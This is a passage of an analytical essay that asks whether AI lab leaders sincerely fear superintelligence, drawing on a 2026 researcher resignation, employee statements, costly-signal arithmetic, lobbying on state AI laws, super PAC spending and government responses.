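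The warnings also gave Anthropic's opponents material to use against the sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to the public markets. David Sacks, an investor close to Trump who accuses Anthropic of exploiting fear for political advantage, demanded in September that the company pause the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. DMNews reports both interventions. Neither stopped the sale, but a delay could have cost the company billions, so inventing the danger as marketing would have been a large risk for an uncertain benefit.

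At the opening ceremony on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. On 30 November the company announced the delay in training its next model. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing had treated pacing, apart from the outside evaluators, as something for the whole industry to do together. The delay therefore went further than the filing had suggested, and Anthropic announced it after receiving the investors' money. A cynic will find that timing suspicious, though a sincere chief executive might also have waited in order to protect the sale. The share price after 30 November is a better guide than the debut to how investors feel about safety, because the delay was new information and slowed Anthropic down.

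## What employees say and what it costs them

Employees hear what their leaders say when no investors or journalists are present, and a few have given up money or a job to talk about it. Their statements are good evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but weaker evidence of the chief executives' own beliefs.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, rather than on safety. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026)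 points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also did not think private companies should decide on their own to build such systems, and he said the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In the next line, reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press "to sound sensible". In private, he said, they "express fear" (quoted in the technology blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). If the warnings were insincere, we would expect them to express more alarm in public than in private.

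Coxon was not especially well placed to know. By his own account, he had been at Anthropic for four months. He told TIME that people at OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years, found it hard to speak candidly because so much leaked. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which reprints the interview, adds that this made the executives' true views harder to discern. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, distrusts Anthropic and its leaders, but still found Coxon's interviews vague and wanted harder evidence of what he had seen. Coxon's account agrees with the emails that OpenAI's founders wrote in 2016, but it is a general impression.

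His colleagues' replies carried more weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that "extreme caution" was now needed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment.

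Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two, if the labs spent it on alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk". The next day he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. According to paddo, he also told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

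The blogger Paddo points out that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei proposed a pace that would let training continue. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair in September, but in November Anthropic delayed its next training run. Nobody has shown that Coxon's posts caused the delay.

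### Was it marketing?

Axios found that many people read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. To someone buying shares, the claim that AI could kill everyone would make the technology sound powerful, but the admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence would make the company sound unready. Axios compares the post to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to prevent it.

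Anthropic has more to lose from such an admission than most companies. It has long pitched itself as the more responsible lab, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes. Its official reply to Coxon read like marketing copy. The company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Coxon's posts make even less sense as an advertisement for Anthropic, since he accused the company by name of irresponsibility. A reader could still suspect him of promoting himself or a cause, and sceptics looked for signs of both.

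They began with his short time at the company. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months. Paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months, and mentions critics who say six weeks. The difference affects how much he gave up by leaving. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep. By Coxon's account, he left two months short of that and would have had his first shares in early November, shortly before they began trading on the 19th. By the critics' account, he had longer to wait. In either case he left with no Anthropic shares, and he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

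The sceptics also found that Coxon had planned the announcement. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo infers that Coxon had given the press the story under embargo, as people who leave with a message usually do. Some critics also alleged a money trail to fellowships for AI safety advocates. Paddo considers that claim weaker, though nobody had answered it. If true, it would show that Coxon had allies among campaigners, who presumably share his fear, but not that he was lying about it.

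Coxon's plans are a more concrete reason for caution. He told TIME he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Someone who wants to warn the public for a living benefits from a resignation that more than 100 million people have seen.

### How much a sacrifice should count

A simple calculation shows why a costly act says more about belief than a free one, and how far doubts like these should reduce its value. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether an AI researcher means what he says about extinction. The reader then sees the researcher do something, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule:

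new odds = old odds × (share of sincere researchers who would do it ÷ share of insincere researchers who would do it)

The percentages in the first two columns of figures are invented for illustration.

| What the researcher does | Sincere researchers who would do it | Insincere researchers who would do it | Reader's new probability that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a free public statement | 90% | 60% | 60% |
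| Resigns in public and gives up shares | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Keeps the job | 95% | 99.5% | 49% |

In this example, 90 percent of sincere people and 60 percent of insincere people would sign, so if the odds that someone is sincere start at 1:1, a signature raises them to 3:2, a probability of 60 percent. Few people of either kind would resign and give up their shares, but sincere people are ten times as likely to do so. Resigning therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 percent.

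The last row deals with a common objection, that the staff cannot really believe the warnings because nearly all of them stay. If only one sincere researcher in twenty would ever resign, then sincere and insincere researchers both normally stay, and seeing someone stay lowers the estimated probability that they are sincere by only one percentage point. The objection is stronger if you think a sincere person would almost certainly leave. Even if a sincere researcher had only a 50 percent chance of resigning, staying would lower the probability of sincerity to about one in three.

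The questions about Coxon affect the second column, because an insincere person might resign for fame or a new career, especially if he kept valuable shares in a former employer. If that raises the insincere figure from 0.5 to 2 percent, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and the reader ends up 71 percent confident that he is sincere. That is still a bigger shift than the one produced by the statement that required no sacrifice. The example also assumes that a person is either sincere or insincere, though people can half believe something, or believe it more on some days than others. Coxon told TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" the thought that everything might go wrong.

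Most public support for the slowdown belongs near the top of the table. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) describes Musk's endorsement of Amodei as three words that required no sacrifice from him. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so an employee at either company risked little by adding a name. Hubinger took a bigger risk, although he kept his job. He embarrassed his employer weeks before its share sale, and he wrote several days before Amodei publicly took Coxon's side.

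Multiplying the odds again for every colleague who agreed would overstate the evidence, because each reply made the next one safer. Mowshowitz called this a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden a view reveal it once they see others do so. If he is right, Benton's reply supports the idea that the fear was already common inside Anthropic, but it is not independent of Hubinger's.

The size of a warning's audience is not evidence of sincerity. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while a very similar resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026 and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing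 it.

### Earlier departures

Coxon was the latest of several researchers to leave a lab with a warning, and they gave up very different things. Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, and later put the odds of extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 percent. After a long and well-paid career, he probably lost less money by leaving than a younger colleague would have. Mills makes the same point about other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, since they had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares.

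Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote the 2024 post that drew 6.1 million views. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever resigned the same month. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded his own company to build safe superintelligence. Their exits are good evidence that they disagreed with OpenAI, but researchers in such demand can leave on principle without giving up much. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril" and reached about a million people. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which would be a larger sacrifice than Leike's if he keeps to it.

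Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, risked the most money. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, even though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He had already earned those shares, whereas Coxon gave up shares he had not yet received. It is hard to see what an insincere person would have gained by refusing, because few people outside the field had heard of Kokotajlo and nobody could have promised him a large audience.

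### Limits on what staff may say

Kokotajlo's refusal helped to expose the agreement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman apologised within days, saying he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. The documents make his ignorance harder to accept, though chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely. The day after Vox published the documents, OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

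A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is less clear. On the 9th, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

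The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

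Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing what the researchers sent. A lab has good reasons to guard its technical secrets, and an employee with a real concern about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But the dismissals came less than a month after Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished a form of openness it had just promised to expand. The company needs clear rules about what staff may tell an evaluator if its own account is right, and it would benefit from publishing them.

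The 2024 agreement fits a company that uses fear selectively as publicity about as well as it fits one that dislikes all talk of doom. It covered criticism of OpenAI and would have left a former employee free to praise the company and predict the apocalypse. A company that wanted fear as publicity could welcome employees' warnings that AI may be powerful enough to end civilisation, because they advertise its product, and still want to stop employees from calling the company careless.

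The restrictions count against a cruder version of the marketing theory, in which the labs want their staff to frighten people as much as possible. The warnings that spread furthest in 2024 and 2026 combined a general danger with a complaint about a particular employer, and a company can't easily encourage warnings about the danger without also getting the complaints. Amodei's plea in January 2026 to avoid "doomerism" also suggests that he wanted to limit alarm. Shultz notes that The American Prospect reported in September that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. A company might do this to keep its staff physically safe, but it would not treat activists this way if it thought they were helping to sell its product.

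### Why believers work there

Employees' testimony should be treated with care mainly because they chose where to work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* divides the staff of AI companies into people who think AI will kill everyone without them and people who think AI will save everyone because of them. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has less reason to work at these companies, and someone who thinks nobody should build it usually won't apply. When Hubinger says that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, he may be describing his colleagues accurately, but Anthropic attracts people who believe this, so their agreement is good evidence that they are sincere but does little to show that they are right.

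Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI had "many more people" who were there just for the money or had not thought much about the stakes. If he is right, Hubinger's post and Anthropic's survey of its employees are not reliable guides to what OpenAI's staff believe. The survey also covered only those who responded.

People also adjust their beliefs to suit their position without noticing. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people read the same case file and negotiate over a damages claim from a real road accident. Some pairs learned which side each person represented before reading the file, and others learned it afterwards. The pairs who knew their sides beforehand disagreed more about what a judge would award and more often failed to settle.

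AI researchers have a much larger stake in their own case. Self-interest does not obviously explain why anyone would believe that their work might kill everyone, since the thought is unpleasant. It better explains the belief that a worse company or country will build the technology if they stop, which lets a frightened person keep an interesting job and valuable shares. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. The belief about rivals may still be correct, and the people who hold it may be entirely honest, but it deserves more suspicion than the fear of the technology.

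Coxon described his former colleagues as resigned more than scheming. He said many of those he consulted before he left agreed that the industry was taking serious risks, but they had accepted that the race would go on and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. His account explains why people who fear the technology might stay, but it comes from someone who left, and some of the people he describes may stay for the pay.

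None of this settles what the chief executives believe. A leader who privately thought the danger absurd would still have good reason to employ people who took it seriously, because they work hard for a cause and their presence reassures customers. Such a leader would not have to lie to them very often. Amodei has made the same argument as his frightened staff for years, so his beliefs are probably close to theirs. That is harder to say of Altman, who runs a larger and more mixed workforce and whose honesty several witnesses questioned at the Musk trial.

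Employees could help most by describing specific conversations, with names and dates, as Sutskever's 2016 email does for OpenAI's founders. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement gave departing staff a strong financial reason not to publish such accounts if they made the company look bad.

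## Lobbying, political spending and positions on laws

A law can cost a company money for years, so a company's response to a proposed law can reveal more about its leaders' beliefs than an essay does. But some critics think the largest AI companies want strict rules as protection from competitors, which would make a chief executive's support for such rules less revealing.

### The capture argument and the people who make it

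According to this argument, the leaders of the largest labs warn of catastrophe and then propose that anyone who trains a powerful model should need a government licence. Getting one would take safety tests, security and lawyers, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Developers of open models also could not promise a regulator that nobody will misuse their models, because they publish the weights and cannot control what other people do with them. Small and open developers would drop out, and the large labs would keep the market.

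The day after the extinction statement of May 2023, The Conversation published an early version of this argument by an AI researcher, who pointed out that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published papers, so rivals could copy it. A memo reportedly leaked from Google made the same point in its title, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". Mostaque, whose company Stability AI gave its image models away, said that licences "are a kinda moat".

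Four better-known people have made the same accusation, and each had a stake in the outcome. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers wanted a ban so they could sell it illegally at a high price. Andreessen likened chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that a licensing requirement could shut out of the market.

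Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, which benefit from cheap open models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture the same month, while he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is also a technology investor, and the state laws he blamed on Anthropic were an obstacle to the administration's policy.

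Their interests do not make them wrong, and Andreessen's comparison usefully allows for sincere and self-interested people wanting the same law. It also implies that if licences protect the large labs from competition, those labs should keep asking for them, want them to cover small and open developers, and welcome strict bills when legislators write them.

### What Altman asked Congress for

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. He also said the rules should weigh most heavily on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and should not slow start-ups or open-source projects. Critics who cite the hearing as the classic attempt at regulatory capture usually leave out this second point. But an exemption is easy to promise, and a legislature could have dropped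 it later.

In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous". In an October 2026 interview with Politico, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises, he took a position between his two earlier ones. He wants limits and compulsory tests for frontier models, but no licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happen as a result.

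A company that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for the opposite, since its cheaper competitors sell models a generation behind. Altman's reversal in 2025 also weakens the capture argument, because he rejected the licensing that was supposed to protect OpenAI. The reversal does him little credit, though. Congress was not close to passing a licensing law in 2023 or 2025, so neither statement put OpenAI at much risk. Both statements also suited the people in power. In 2023 he was speaking to senators who were worried about AI, and in 2025 to a Republican-led committee under a president who opposed regulation.

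By 2026 Altman was making a version of the capture accusation. According to Huxiu, he said it was completely unacceptable for one San Francisco lab to control the technology and hand out its benefits, referring to Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) had promised in its June policy agenda to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". OpenAI has an obvious reason to adopt that principle, since its largest rival is asking for stricter rules.

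### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

OpenAI had already lobbied for lighter regulation in Europe when Altman called for licences in Washington. TIME obtained documents showing that the company lobbied European officials over the draft AI Act in September 2022. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, the category with the heaviest duties, and that only certain uses of it might be. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the remark within days.

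This is defensible, because the Act's high-risk category mostly covered uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and a person can think it badly suited to general models while wanting strict control of much more capable ones. But it is also the pattern Bristow and colleagues describe, in which a company calls for rules on extreme future systems while its current products escape regulation.

### Positions on state laws

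American states acted before Congress, and their bills forced the companies to respond to specific proposals. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe if their models cost more than $100 million to train, and would have made them liable if they failed to do so. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

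| Law | Company | Position | Where it took the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Against; wanted federal rules instead | Letter to the bill's author, August 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Google and Meta | Against | Letters to the bill's author, summer 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Letters, July and August 2024 |
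| SB 1047 | xAI | In favour, through Musk | Post on X, August 2024 |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | In favour before it passed | Company blog, September 2025 |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Asked that companies following European or federal rules count as compliant | Letter to the governor, August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Meta | Called it "a positive step" once it was law | Spokesman's statement, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic | A co-founder criticised the draft; the company welcomed the final law | Post on X, June 2025; press statement, December 2025 |
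| RAISE Act | OpenAI | Welcomed the final law and asked for a federal one | Press statement, December 2025 |

SB 1047 is the most informative case because it was the strictest bill. OpenAI opposed it fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for something stricter. OpenAI said safety rules should be national, a common argument among companies that sell in all fifty states. But Congress had passed no such rules, so in practice the choice was between California's bill and no law. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm, who have accused AI companies of wanting regulation to keep out competitors, also opposed the bill. OpenAI's opposition counts against that accusation.

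Anthropic's record is better but not perfect. Before giving SB 1047 its lukewarm approval, it asked legislators to drop a planned new agency and to stop the state from penalising a company before any harm had occurred. A company that expects irreversible disaster should want some enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, although the ban would have spared his company all of these laws.

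Musk's support for SB 1047 counts in his favour, since the bill would have covered xAI. But it would equally have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

### Whom the enacted laws burden

The state laws place their main duties on large AI developers, whereas laws captured by those companies wouldburden small rivals. New York's law applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California uses the same revenue threshold to define large developers and gives lighter duties to smaller firms that train a model above the law's computing threshold. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according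 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws applies to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model.

The cost of compliance could still fall unevenly among companies above the revenue threshold. Suppose every company had to spend $10 million a year (an invented figure). A developer with revenue of exactly $500 million would spend 2 percent of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year, would spend about 0.015 percent. The smaller developer would be at a disadvantage, which fits the capture argument. But any company that trains frontier models already spends tens of millions of dollars or more on computing, so another $10 million is unlikely to drive it out of the market.

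The same arithmetic is a reason not to give the big labs much credit for accepting these laws. In New York the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes that quarter. The bill the legislature passed had allowed $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the figure down before signing. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker version. A company's support for a law that costs it so little is almost no evidence that it would accept one that could halt a training run.

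Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who criticised the New York draft, said its fines could endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it did not apply to those companies. Clark may have misread the bill, but a company trying to drive out small competitors would probably not have raised this objection.

### The money in the 2026 elections

American law lets a "super PAC" spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The donors were split into two sides, which spent much of the money against each other. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, nevertheless treats them as one small faction buying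 the policies it wants.

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, started in August 2025. In spring 2026, it said its network had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its main donors are Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026).

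The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. That condition matters less than it seems, because money for advocacy frees other money for campaigns, and the nonprofit does not have to name its other donors.

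The two networks are closer on policy than their attacks on each other suggest. Both accept some guardrails, such as protections for children online, and they differ mainly over whether a federal law should override state laws. Anthropic's $20 million gift was less than a tenth of one percent of the $30 billion it raised from investors the same month. The gift shows which policy the company prefers, but it was hardly a sacrifice. The hostility it drew from the Trump administration probably hurt the company more.

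The biggest contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and suspected the group knew it had not caused the defeat.

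The contest was embarrassing for OpenAI. Six months after the company welcomed New York's law, a group that its president had given $25 million was trying to keep one of the law's authors out of Congress. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published three weeks before the vote, said that companies like OpenAI should be clear about their positions and how they advocate for them. It also told congressional staff that no outside group spoke for the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that the statement did not mention that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had advised on setting up the group.

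OpenAI's own employees objected to Leading the Future. Inc. (2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates who favour regulation. Some also gave to Guardrails, a super PAC meant to counter Leading the Future. By the end of June, Guardrails had raised about $742,000 and Leading the Future nearly $76 million. Brockman had promised Leading the Future $50 million but stopped halfway, a decision that *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes to pressure from staff. He had written to them in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction, and apologised for the trouble the group had caused the company but not for the group's aims. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reprints the message.

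Meta, spending on its own, put $65 million into four committees that supported AI-friendly candidates, many of them in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to data centres. It took back $25 million over the summer, according to a New York Times report cited in Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Zuckerberg has never emphasised the danger of superintelligence, so Meta's conduct is at least consistent with his words. Its spending also shows that a company can try to shape AI law on a large scale without warning about extinction.

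AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the tracker Tech Influence Watch that Sataua cites. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the vote, and its side lost its most expensive competitive race of the autumn, for the Senate in South Carolina. White (2026), who runs the tracker, reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the Public First network helped to unseat a Republican in Colorado, but adds that the industry's other groups would probably not regard this as a victory. Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Huxiu reports that he no longer gives to candidates.

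### Anthropic and the activists

Daniel Boguslaw's September 2026 report in The American Prospect on Anthropic's monitoring of activists relied on job advertisements and a 2025 podcast interview with two of the company's security managers.

In the interview, one manager said a monitoring service called Samdesk had warned the company that protesters had moved a demonstration forward. The hour's notice let an Anthropic executive avoid it and enter a hotel by a service door. The other manager spoke of predicting and preventing incidents rather than reacting to them. A job advertisement from August offered up to $230,000 a year for a specialist to investigate threats, including "activism", terrorism and crime. The company also keeps files on "persons of interest" and reports some people to the police. It reported a man who had told Claude that he owned a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights",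 which he later said was a joke, but it would not show the police the messages.

Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* worried that as AI companies become more hated, they will report too many people to the police.

Much of this is ordinary corporate security, and Boguslaw describes only one case that involved a protest. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists lawful opposition alongside violence. We can't tell from any of this whether Amodei believes his warnings, but it suggests that Anthropic treats opposition to rapid AI development partly as a security problem, which fits poorly with its reputation as the responsible lab.

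### How well the capture argument fits each company

OpenAI fits the capture argument poorly. It opposed the strictest bill, rejected prior approval and wants older models left alone. Its record looks more like that of a company that supports regulation in general but resists specific rules. That may be changing. In September 2026, around the time of the calls for a slowdown, Lehane said that OpenAI backed two bipartisan federal bills that would force AI labs to accept independent audits, Yildirim reports. She also reports that the company is backing a new group that will try to prevent local bans on data centres. These positions can be consistent, since a ban in one county merely moves the data centre to another, but OpenAI is again favouring the rule that burdens it less.

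It is harder to tell whether Anthropic is motivated by regulatory capture or conviction, because either would lead it to ask for regulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), no lab has pushed harder for it. Anthropic has proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. This proposal comes closest to the licence that Ng and LeCun feared. Whether it would protect Anthropic from competition depends on how many developers it covered, and the laws Anthropic has supported so far exempt small ones.

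The accusation is more convincing when it concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. The American Conservative sees an "obvious desire to pull up the ladder", since American companies also use distillation to compete with each other. Restrictions would protect Anthropic's sales whether or not AI threatened anyone's life, so Anthropic's support for them isn't evidence that it fears AI.

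In *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, Aronoff (2026) makes the broader complaint that attention to chief executives' opinions crowds out debate about how to regulate their companies. Executives can have this kind of influence without rules that keep out competitors. If legislators spend a year choosing between Altman's plan and Amodei's, both men have already benefited, even if they sincerely disagree.

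Anthropic has had some experience of the government control it asks for. In the summer of 2026 the White House pointed out a security weakness in the company's models, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that took the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reports. Anthropic, too, had supported regulation in general and then resisted a particular decision, though it may have been right about the weakness. A regulator that screened every advanced model would produce many more such disputes, and Anthropic would lose some of them. Amodei still proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI development that November, after seeing what a government order could do to his company's sales.

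## How political leaders took up talk of superintelligence

A company can propose a legal limit on the pace of AI, but only governments can make its rivals obey one. The effect claim about elites therefore depends largely on what heads of government and legislators did after they heard the warnings. Many of these leaders have repeated the warnings since 2023 but drawn very different conclusions. President Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" but called the danger a hoax.

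### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Politicians did not always grasp the warnings they heard. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence. Blumenthal then said that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later, so he did not first hear of the subject from it. Two months before the meeting, his government had published a "pro-innovation" policy for AI that involved no new laws. In June he announced a summit on AI safety.

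In a speech that October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, whose staff watched Mythos and GPT-6 Astra break into simulated networks in 2026. The warnings helped one government gain the means to check some of the companies' statements,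 but did not lead it to impose any legal duty on those companies.

The summit was also the critics' best example of talk about superintelligence distracting from AI's present harms. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Sunak in a letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. In a speech in London on the opening day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. But President Biden had signed an order two days earlier that dealt with discrimination, fraud and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, so the distraction claim fits Sunak's agenda much better than Biden's.

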